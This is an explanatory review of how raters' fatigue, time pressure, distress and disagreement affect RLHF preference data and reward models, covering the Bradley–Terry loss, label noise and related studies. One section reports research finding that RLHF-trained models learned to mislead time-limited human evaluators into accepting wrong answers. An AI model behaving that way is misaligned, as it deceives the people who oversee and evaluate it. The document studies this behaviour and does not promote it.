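# Assessing and weighting raters' cognitive state and coherence in preference feedback for AI training

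## How people's comparisons become a training signal

Companies train AI language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but does not make it a good assistant. Later stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shape how it answers. In RLHF, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training then moves the model towards the kind of response that people pick.

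The raters who make these comparisons may be paid contractors or ordinary users of a product. Some judge carefully, while others are rushing, have been rating for nine hours, or have just read something upsetting. The standard method counts all their judgments equally. It is unclear whether it should, and whether anyone could measure a rater's condition accurately and lawfully enough to weight judgments differently. There is little direct evidence on preference raters, but the training process is well documented, and most of the difficulty can be seen by following a single judgment after the rater submits it.

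### From the screen to the trained model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described the procedure behind an early Anthropic assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two possible responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and marked on a graded scale how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight". Each training example therefore contained a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no information about the worker or the circumstances of the choice. At one stage, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so the cognitive state of a few people could affect much of it.

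*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting.

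Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model being trained then writes new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. Any mistakes the reward model has learned then affect the scores of responses that no person has compared.

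Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's score and keeps the same formula linking scores to choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the derivation.

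### The formula and the loss

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100%, and large negative numbers approach zero. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the difference in score. With β = 1 and A one point ahead, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. With β = 3, the same lead gives 95%. With β = 0, the scores have no effect and each response has a 50% chance.

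Only the gap between scores matters, so adding five points to every response changes nothing. A less obvious consequence is that β and the gap enter only as a product. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the gap may be one point with β = 1, or two points with β = 0.5. Careful raters facing a close call and careless raters facing an easy one can leave the same record, and telling them apart takes some further evidence, such as a comparison of raters with one another. Most papers set β to 1 and leave it out of the formula. (Many also use the letter β for the strength of the penalty on straying from the starting model, which is an unrelated quantity.)

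To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that shrinks as the recorded choices become more probable under the model:

L = − Σᵢ log σ(β(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)))

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the dataset, wᵢ is the response that won comparison i, and lᵢ is the one that lost. Each comparison contributes one unweighted term, and β is the same constant throughout. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs within each ranking, which corrects for the number of responses on the screen but not for anything about the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism.

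Suppose two raters compare the same pair of responses at a point in training when the reward model scores A one point above B, with β = 1. The first has slept well, reads both responses to the end and picks A, which adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. The second is finishing a long shift, skims and picks B, which adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. The total is 1.63. It would be the same if the rested rater had picked B and the tired one A, because the loss does not depend on who made each choice or when.

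The tired rater's choice also affects the scores more. Each comparison pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had assigned to the other choice, so the rested rater's choice pushes towards A with a strength of 0.27 and the tired rater's pushes towards B with a strength of 0.73. Any judgment that contradicts the current model pushes harder, whether the rater made a mistake or noticed something the model had missed. If these two comparisons were the only evidence about the pair, the loss would be smallest where A and B score the same, and the reward model would treat the pair as a tie even though one rater had seen the difference clearly and the other had hardly read the responses.

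### Four reasons for the same disagreement

The two raters contradict each other in the dataset, but fatigue is only one possible cause of such contradictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue alongside expertise, culture and the wording of instructions, and distinguishes labelling mistakes from questions that have several good answers. Weighting judgments requires separating four causes.

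The example describes a passing state, in which the same person might well answer differently if asked at another time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, expected fatigue to lower the quality of later judgments and distraction to make them inconsistent, but they knew of no study that had measured either effect on raters in this kind of training.

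A rater's lasting skill is separate from their temporary cognitive state, since a rested novice can still miss a bug in code. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared ordinary crowd workers with screened domain experts in MultiPref, a preference dataset built with both. The two groups often disagreed on individual items, but their judgments ranked the models in exactly the same order. The matching rankings are reassuring for leaderboards, but the disagreement on items may be a problem for reward models, which learn from individual items. The paper only conjectures this effect and did not train a reward model to test it.

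Raters also disagree because they hold different values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed about the safety of AI answers about mental health. It describes this disagreement as "framework-based and normative" because the experts started from different professional ideas of what a good answer is. Being better rested would not have made them agree, and a method that marked the minority as unreliable would favor the majority's idea of a good answer.

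Finally, the comparison itself may be ambiguous. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and averaged the score gap between the two responses in each comparison. In one comparison, a user had asked for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program. The average gap was 0.0027, and a rater could reasonably have chosen either. In another, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The models scored the chosen response 5.86 points lower on average. This looks like an error, but the record would be the same whether the rater was exhausted, misread the task or clicked the wrong button.

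The causes also combine, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) stresses in its taxonomy of disagreement. A tired rater facing a near-tie is an obvious case.

### Coherence, reliability and being right

Proposals for sorting good judgments from bad often use two measures, coherence and reliability. Coherence is how consistently a rater answers when the same question is repeated, either reworded or with the two responses in the opposite order. It can be measured from the rater's answers alone. (The later section "Testing whether a rater's answers are coherent" covers ways of testing it.) Reliability is the estimated probability that a recorded judgment matches the one the method is meant to learn. Estimating it requires a target, such as the majority's choice, an expert's verdict or a set of questions with known answers.

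A rater can be coherent or reliable and still be wrong. A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly coherent. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, and a rater can do that consistently for months. Measures of reliability reproduce every fault in the target they compare raters against. If the target is the majority's choice and most raters like the response with the dead links, the one person who clicks the links and rejects the response will be scored as unreliable.

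A rater may sometimes have no preference for a comparison to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that recorded choices range from stable preferences, to weak ones that the task partly creates, to answers with no preference behind them. A rater with no preference between the two running-routine responses could pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake.

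### How often raters agree

Two raters choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. Early studies found agreement rates about midway between that level and 100%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that raters comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not gone through the screening test.

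Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers, based on about 320 comparisons that the researchers suspected were a poor sample. People often compare the numbers above with this figure, but it doesn't measure agreement among the raters, and it doesn't show that one company had worse raters than the other.

If every pair had a right answer and raters erred independently and equally often, agreement of 73% would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But this estimate counts differing values and ambiguous questions as error, and it misses mistakes that raters share, so the true error rate could be above or below 16%.

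Newer agreement rates are no higher. Experts grading professional work for the benchmark *GDPval* (2025) agreed on 71% of comparisons. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Both projects collected these judgments for evaluation, not training.

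In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters and reported a weighted kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect; the weighted version penalises larger disagreements more.) Three to five people judged each item, but the team kept only the three judgments closest to one another, then removed items where those three were still far apart. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) computed a kappa of 0.389 across the individual raters of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the 0.89 measures agreement only among the judgments left after filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often people agree.

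*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is tiny, with a margin of error above ten points either way, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. Still, people's skill and values don't shift much in three days, so most of the changes must come from the raters' state or from close calls on which they had no settled preference. The experiment could not separate the two.

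### Where human comparisons still count

In 2022, human comparisons were the main way of teaching a model how to answer. Developers now use other methods as well. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, they reward the model for passing the check. They also use AI models to judge pairs in place of people. Some pairs need no judge. For example, a developer can ask for a text in lower case, ask again without that condition, and label the first response as better.

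People are still needed to compare responses when there is no checkable answer. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Some of these comparisons come from specialists, whom OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring despite having the strongest models, as Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA observed in 2025. Others come from users, as when ChatGPT shows two responses side by side and asks which is better. A developer can set a contractor's hours but can't control when users answer or what mood they are in.

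AI judges do not tire, but they cannot simply replace human raters. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined three AI judges, which agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. All three tended to prefer whichever response came second, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. In the study of users' own queries, an AI judge predicted people's clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy, while a small model fitted to other participants' comparisons reached 72.8%.

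The public does not know how much of a leading model's training still relies on human comparisons. Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of the whole process. Few developers release their comparisons with an account of how they gathered them, and companies seldom share the instructions they give raters.

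## Evidence that fatigue, time pressure and mental load change judgments

Companies that keep their preference data private also withhold the records needed to see how working conditions affect it, such as who made each comparison, at what hour, and after how many others. Outside researchers therefore rely on small experiments with people who judge AI outputs, larger studies of other labelling work, and long-disputed psychology research on whether making decisions tires people. The few experiments on AI outputs are the closest to preference rating.

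Fatigue builds up from work already done. Time pressure comes from a limit that someone else sets, though a rater can also hurry without one. Mental load is how much a person has to keep in mind to do the task. A rater at the end of a long shift may experience all three at once, but an experiment on one of them provides little evidence about the others.

### People judging AI outputs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a fixed time to decide whether a model's answer was correct. They compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 sampled questions for each. For the reading task, they hired 35 evaluators on the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage,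 and was shown a model's argument for one of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

After RLHF, evaluators accepted the model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted and the share of all their judgments that were wrong.

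| Task, and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; evaluators with no time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading; users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming; two simple automatic tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

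Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the model's outputs after RLHF.

These results don't measure the effect of time pressure, because only the model changed between conditions. The time limits were the same before and after RLHF, and no group worked without one. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The reading limit probably did hurt their accuracy, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Even before RLHF, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But without an untimed group judging the same arguments, it's unclear how much of that error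 the time limit caused.

The first row of the table also gives reason to doubt that unhurried feedback would have prevented the problem. The reward model in that row learned from evaluators who were told to do their best with no time limit, yet training against it still raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points, about as much as training against the Arena users' preferences did. The two sets of feedback differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging speed.

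Mental load comes up in an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Subjects compared short routes taken by a vehicle that gained and lost points as it moved around a grid. The researchers taught some subjects to prefer the route that collected more points, and others to prefer the route with less regret, meaning that the driver's choices came closer to the best available ones. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs. When subjects judged routes in the game they had trained on, both trained groups' choices fitted the rule they had learned significantly better than an untrained group's choices did.

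Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then taught the same rules to new subjects and had them judge a different game, with a spaceship and a new scoring system. The points rule still influenced judgments, but the regret rule had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game had overloaded and tired the subjects. In support, they reported that subjects in the regret group rated their own focus and ability to follow the rule significantly lower than subjects in the points group did.

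That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the load while holding the rule fixed. People who find a rule hard to apply may say that they lost focus whether or not they were tired. The researchers also offered a competing explanation: untrained subjects already judged much as the regret rule recommends, so training had little room to improve them. With ten people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A reward function learned from the supposedly overloaded group's judgments still led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the untrained group's judgments.

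*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides the closest thing to a record of preference raters working through many comparisons. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, reading two stories of about 450 words for each pair and rating them on six dimensions. The researchers logged the time for each pair, in order, to watch for fatigue. The median was 5.2 minutes, so a typical rater would have needed about five hours, but individual raters' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest rater kept a steady pace throughout, with no sign of starting to rush. Excluding that rater changed the results about as much as excluding one of the much slower raters.

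This is mildly reassuring about the fast rater, who may just read quickly. It isn't direct evidence about fatigue, since a tired person can keep the same pace and take in less. To detect that, the researchers would have needed to repeat some early pairs near the end and see whether the answers changed.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI suggestions, found that the link between time and accuracy depended on the analysis. Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). But when the researchers divided people into four groups by time spent and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and task version, the slower groups were more accurate and let fewer of the AI's mistakes through. They also wrongly changed more suggestions that had been right. The researchers didn't assign people to work fast or slowly, so the slower groups could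 include both careful and confused people.

Later judgments can also look worse for reasons unrelated to the rater. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 2,033 crowd workers which of two clips showed a simulated figure standing, walking or running better. Fifty people judged each pair, and the figure learned from their choices over ten rounds. The researchers trained a second set of figures on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. The two sets performed almost equally well until the last round of feedback, after which the human-trained figures fell behind. On the standing task, they reached 61% of the best achievable performance, compared with 96% for the program-trained figures.

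The rounds in those results were stages in the figure's training, not hours in anyone's working day, so a chart of them is not a fatigue curve, although it could look like one. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and the average person judged 138 pairs. Agreement between workers also rose over the rounds, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, whereas spreading fatigue would have lowered it. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the late weakness to the clips, saying that once the figure was nearly doing the task properly, people could no longer guide it as well as the program could. Language models also improve during training, so a developer who finds that late comparisons are worse than early ones would have to rule out that they were harder before blaming fatigue.

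### Crowd workers over weeks and months

The study most often cited against a fatigue effect is far larger. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours.

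Accuracy changed little between the start and the end of a worker's time on a task, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Workers also became about 25% faster at checking. They were so consistent that their average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

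These figures are good evidence that people don't wear out over months of repetitive work, but much weaker evidence about fatigue within a single day. Hata and colleagues plotted each person's record against the percentage of their total time on the task that had passed. Someone who tired every evening and recovered every night would show a flat line, because every part of the record would include both tired and fresh hours.

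The workers could also stop whenever they wanted, and the researchers suggested that people may have taken breaks or left when they felt tired. The analysis excluded anyone who quit before 100 tasks, including those who found the work exhausting. Another experiment in the paper shows that many workers leave when they can't meet the required standard. The researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a lenient acceptance standard (70% correct on hidden test questions) or a strict one (96%), and showed half of each group their running score. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% in every group, but among the 267 workers who had the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Their leaving kept the average up. A contractor who has to finish a shift can't leave so easily, and the paper contrasts crowd work with a study of US Air Force crews, whose mental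 performance kept deteriorating over long compulsory shifts.

Accuracy is also a crude measure of effort. Over the same period, workers' writing became more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. About 7% of the people writing descriptions settled into stock sentences that would fit almost any picture, and these still counted as correct. A rater comparing two chatbot responses can save effort in many similar ways, for example by comparing their tone without checking their facts, and most preference data has no answer key that would reveal this.

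A newer study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), found the decline that Hata and colleagues did not. The researchers had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, and recorded the time of every label. Kappa among the three fell from 0.92 in the first full batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also produced increasingly long runs of the same label, which the researchers took as a sign of working on autopilot. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, so it doesn't explain the fall.

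Haste doesn't explain the fall in agreement either. The students went from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets where they agreed as on tweets where they disagreed.

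The three students agreed more when they labelled the same tweet closer together in time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels arrived within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers matched the dates to the university calendar and found that the later, more scattered batches coincided with tests, deadlines and preparation for the end of the semester. Fatigue, outside stress, drifting standards and the gap between labels therefore all increased together, and three people are too few to separate their effects. Near-perfect agreement within the same minute could also mean that the students were sitting together, although the software hid their labels from one another. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because three tired people can all wrongly choose "neutral".

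Hata and colleagues measured accuracy on simple facts in a large, shifting group of volunteers, while Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement on a matter of interpretation in a tiny, fixed team with other obligations. The Abdulmumin study is closer to preference rating, especially when a few people supply most of the data, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant, but it is by far the weaker study. Neither team tracked quality from hour to hour within a session.

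### Effects that resemble fatigue

What people have just seen affects their judgments, and any comparison of early and late judgments has to account for this. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for links between neighbouring labels in three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of effects in both directions. An annotator who has just used a label may be more or less likely to use it again, and a poor item can raise or lower the next item's score. A run of identical labels can therefore come from a rested annotator whose last answer is influencing the next.

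*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested five versions of a form for labelling hateful and offensive tweets. The layout alone changed how many tweets people marked as hateful or offensive and how well models trained on their labels performed. The researchers suspected that order and fatigue also affected the labels, partly because survey respondents make more errors on later questions, but they had not yet tested for either. A follow-up by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgments did change with the order in which they saw the items. This doesn't show whether fatigue played a part, because order could affect judgments even if annotators weren't tired. Separating the two effects requires showing different people the same items in different orders, with rest breaks at different points.

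Some papers give figures for fatigue that are assumed rather than measured. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) presents a system that assigns labelling work based partly on annotators' mood and tiredness. In its simulation, fatigue may set in after 50 annotations, and in one worked example the annotator then gets 2% worse at each threshold. The researchers chose these values because they considered them reasonable. A simulation like this can test whether a scheduling method would help under the assumed fatigue pattern, but it isn't evidence that real annotators follow that pattern.

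### Decision fatigue

Much of this work draws on a broader claim that making decisions is tiring, and that people who have made many fall back on the easy or default option. The most famous evidence for this claim is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

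If fatigue or hunger caused all of that, it would be one of the largest effects in psychology, and critics soon proposed other causes. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (*Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, 2011) reported that the cases were not in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeeded much less often, usually went last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, 2016) noted that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would show a falling rate of favourable rulings without being any harsher. His simulations suggested this could account for a good part of the drop.

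The laboratory version of the claim has weaker support. It holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so one demanding task leaves less for the next. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested this in a preregistered study of 2,141 people across 23 laboratories and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used different tasks in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06. Andersson and colleagues (2025) found no evidence for decision fatigue in large-scale field data from healthcare.

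So the parole study is poor support for weighting a rater's judgments by the time since lunch. But the failed replications don't show that long shifts are harmless, because the laboratory tasks lasted only minutes. A person can get through a few minutes of demanding work unaffected and still be careless in the eighth hour or after a bad night. The parole study also measured leniency, not accuracy. Refusal is the obvious default for a parole board, but a rater choosing between two responses has no such default. The nearest equivalents would be habits such as picking the longer response, picking the one on the left, or calling everything a tie, and neither the parole study nor the laboratory studies looked for these.

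### What is known about raters' working conditions

Even a well-established effect would matter only if raters worked in the conditions that produce it. Published accounts of raters' working conditions are incomplete and describe very different arrangements.

Research participants often work under fairly easy conditions. The evaluators on Wen and colleagues' reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, or between $30 and $60 an hour at three minutes per judgment. The crowd workers in the walking-figure study received a fee per pair based on the expected time and could stop at any time without penalty. Hata and colleagues' workers earned about $6 an hour but had up to two and a half hours for a task that took four minutes. Users of public comparison sites set their own pace, and Wen and colleagues note that these anonymous users may spend only a minute or so on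 an evaluation.

In the *Guardian* article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed people who rated the output of Google's AI products through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. One rater said that the time for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. Another had taken the job without being warned that it would involve violent and sexual material. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for specialists. Google said that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, the article describes pressure on people who evaluate chatbots, not on those who produce the comparisons used for training.

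The best-known report of distressing work concerns a related task, sorting text into categories rather than choosing the better of two responses. Perrigo (2023), in *TIME*, described Kenyan workers who labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and self-harm so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic text. Employees of the contractor, Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour and said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the figure at 70. Several workers said the material had left lasting mental scars.

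Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, also find that the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They suggest two ways the strain could still affect comparisons. Raters who move between safety labelling and preference rating for the same vendor may carry the effects with them, and the comparisons may themselves be distressing when a user's prompt is about suicide or abuse. Public sources rarely document how much the two workforces overlap, what order people do the tasks in, or what any one rater has read that day.

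Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that a distressed rater would come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, and delay practical advice. This preference should grow with the rater's cumulative exposure to disturbing material, and should appear in models mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. If many raters shift the same way, collecting more comparisons from them won't average out the shift. The prediction remains a hypothesis, because they present no measurements of raters. They say that testing the link with exposure would require records that only the companies have.

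### What has been shown for preference raters

Researchers have found that people who compare AI outputs work at very different paces, and that one fast rater kept a steady pace through 60 pairs. People applying a complicated rule in an unfamiliar game reported being less focused. People under a time limit make many errors when they check a model's answers, and more when RLHF has made the model persuasive, but no one has measured how much the time limit contributes to these errors. None of these studies randomly assigned preference raters to be rested or tired, or gave the same comparisons to hurried and unhurried groups.

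The claim that quality declines over a campaign comes from three students labelling tweets, and the much larger crowd study found no decline. The claim that distress changes what raters prefer rests on reports of moderators' suffering and on theories of emotion. Long compulsory shifts probably make raters less careful, since they have that effect in other jobs, but nobody outside the companies can yet say by how much, so a weighting scheme that discounts late-day comparisons by a set amount relies on an assumed figure.

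## When poor judgments cancel out and when they bias the model

How much the extra mistakes that raters make in the ninth hour harm the trained model depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. If tired raters err independently and in no particular direction, their errors mostly cancel out, though the developer needs more data to make up for them. If they err mainly on certain prompts, the reward model learns weaker preferences on those prompts than elsewhere. If they start to favour the same kind of response, the reward model learns that bias, and more data only makes it learn the bias more precisely.

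Nobody has measured which of these patterns a rater's cognitive state produces. The evidence on how each pattern affects the model comes mostly from mathematics and from simulations in which researchers deliberately corrupted the labels.

### Random errors cost data

Suppose 90% of attentive raters would prefer response A to response B, but every rater has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong button. The share recorded for A is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the general form:

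recorded P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Here p is the probability without errors, and ε is the chance that an error reverses the judgment. Errors move every pair's probability towards 50%, but not past it while ε is below one half. The reward model still learns that A is better, but with a smaller score gap (1.05 instead of 2.20 in this example, with β = 1).

A rater who guesses on 40% of comparisons does as much damage as one who reverses 20% of them, because half of all guesses match the rater's real preference by luck. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models raters as either fully committed or labelling at random, and offers a lower rationality parameter (β) as an alternative. The two models differ on easy comparisons. With 40% guessing, the share of labels that favour the rater's preferred response can never exceed 80%, however obvious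 the answer. A lower β shrinks every reward gap in proportion and sets no such ceiling.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound on the trained model's error for a version of DPO that corrects for randomly reversed judgments. If a fraction ε of judgments is reversed, the bound is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as it would be with none reversed. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, keeping it the same requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of judgments are reversed, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that the reversal rate is the same for all comparisons and that the developer knows it.

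A simpler calculation gives the same multiple. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied how many judgments it takes to detect that people prefer one model to another. If the better model's win rate exceeds 50% by δ, a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2.63/δ² independent judgments. A 56% win rate requires about 731. If raters reverse 20% of their judgments, the win rate falls to 53.6% and the number required rises to about 2,030, or 2.8 times as many.

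Simulations on real preference data suggest that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well, at least as measured by accuracy, the usual metric. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons after reversing some of them at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on a separate, unaltered set of comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making 25% of the labels random reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804.

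Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, because it only measures how often the right response scores higher, not by how much. In Wu's experiment, the average score gap shrank much faster than accuracy did. The gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because a developer who knew that every gap had halved could halve the penalty for moving away from the starting model and get the same result. But adjusting the penalty wouldn't fix another change that Wu found. Reversing 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29.

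### Errors concentrated on some prompts

A tired rater can still see which of two short replies is ruder, but may give up on two pages of code. Researchers designing training methods for noisy preferences increasingly assume that errors depend on what is being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) names distraction as one cause of reversed labels and lets the chance of a reversal depend on the prompt and the two responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy comparisons in Anthropic's data at 39% and holds that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. That 39% shouldn't be taken as a rate of carelessness, since close calls and differing values also make labels look noisy.

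Errors that favour no particular kind of response still distort the scores if they are more common on some prompts than others. Suppose that on both a short prompt and a long technical one, 80% of attentive raters would prefer the better response, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If raters reverse 5% of their judgments on the short prompt, the recorded share is 77% and the gap is 1.21. If they reverse 30% on the long one, the share is 62% and the gap is 0.49. The same difference in quality then counts for about two and a half times as much on the short prompt. Changing the penalty can't correct this, because the same penalty applies to all prompts. The language model would improve on prompts that were easy to judge and stay closer to its starting behaviour on prompts where raters had given up.

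Wu tested uneven errors by reversing either the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps (the close ones) or the 30% with the largest (the clear ones), then measuring how often the resulting reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels. Reversing the clear comparisons produced disagreement on 23% of test pairs, and reversing a random 30% produced about 20%. Reversing the close comparisons produced 40%, almost as much as the 44% from randomly reversing half of the dataset, which leaves no information in the labels.

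This result is worrying if tired raters fail mainly on close calls, but it overstates the harm that guessing would do. Wu reversed all the close comparisons, whereas a rater who guesses gets about half of them right. No known effect of fatigue would make a rater get them consistently wrong.

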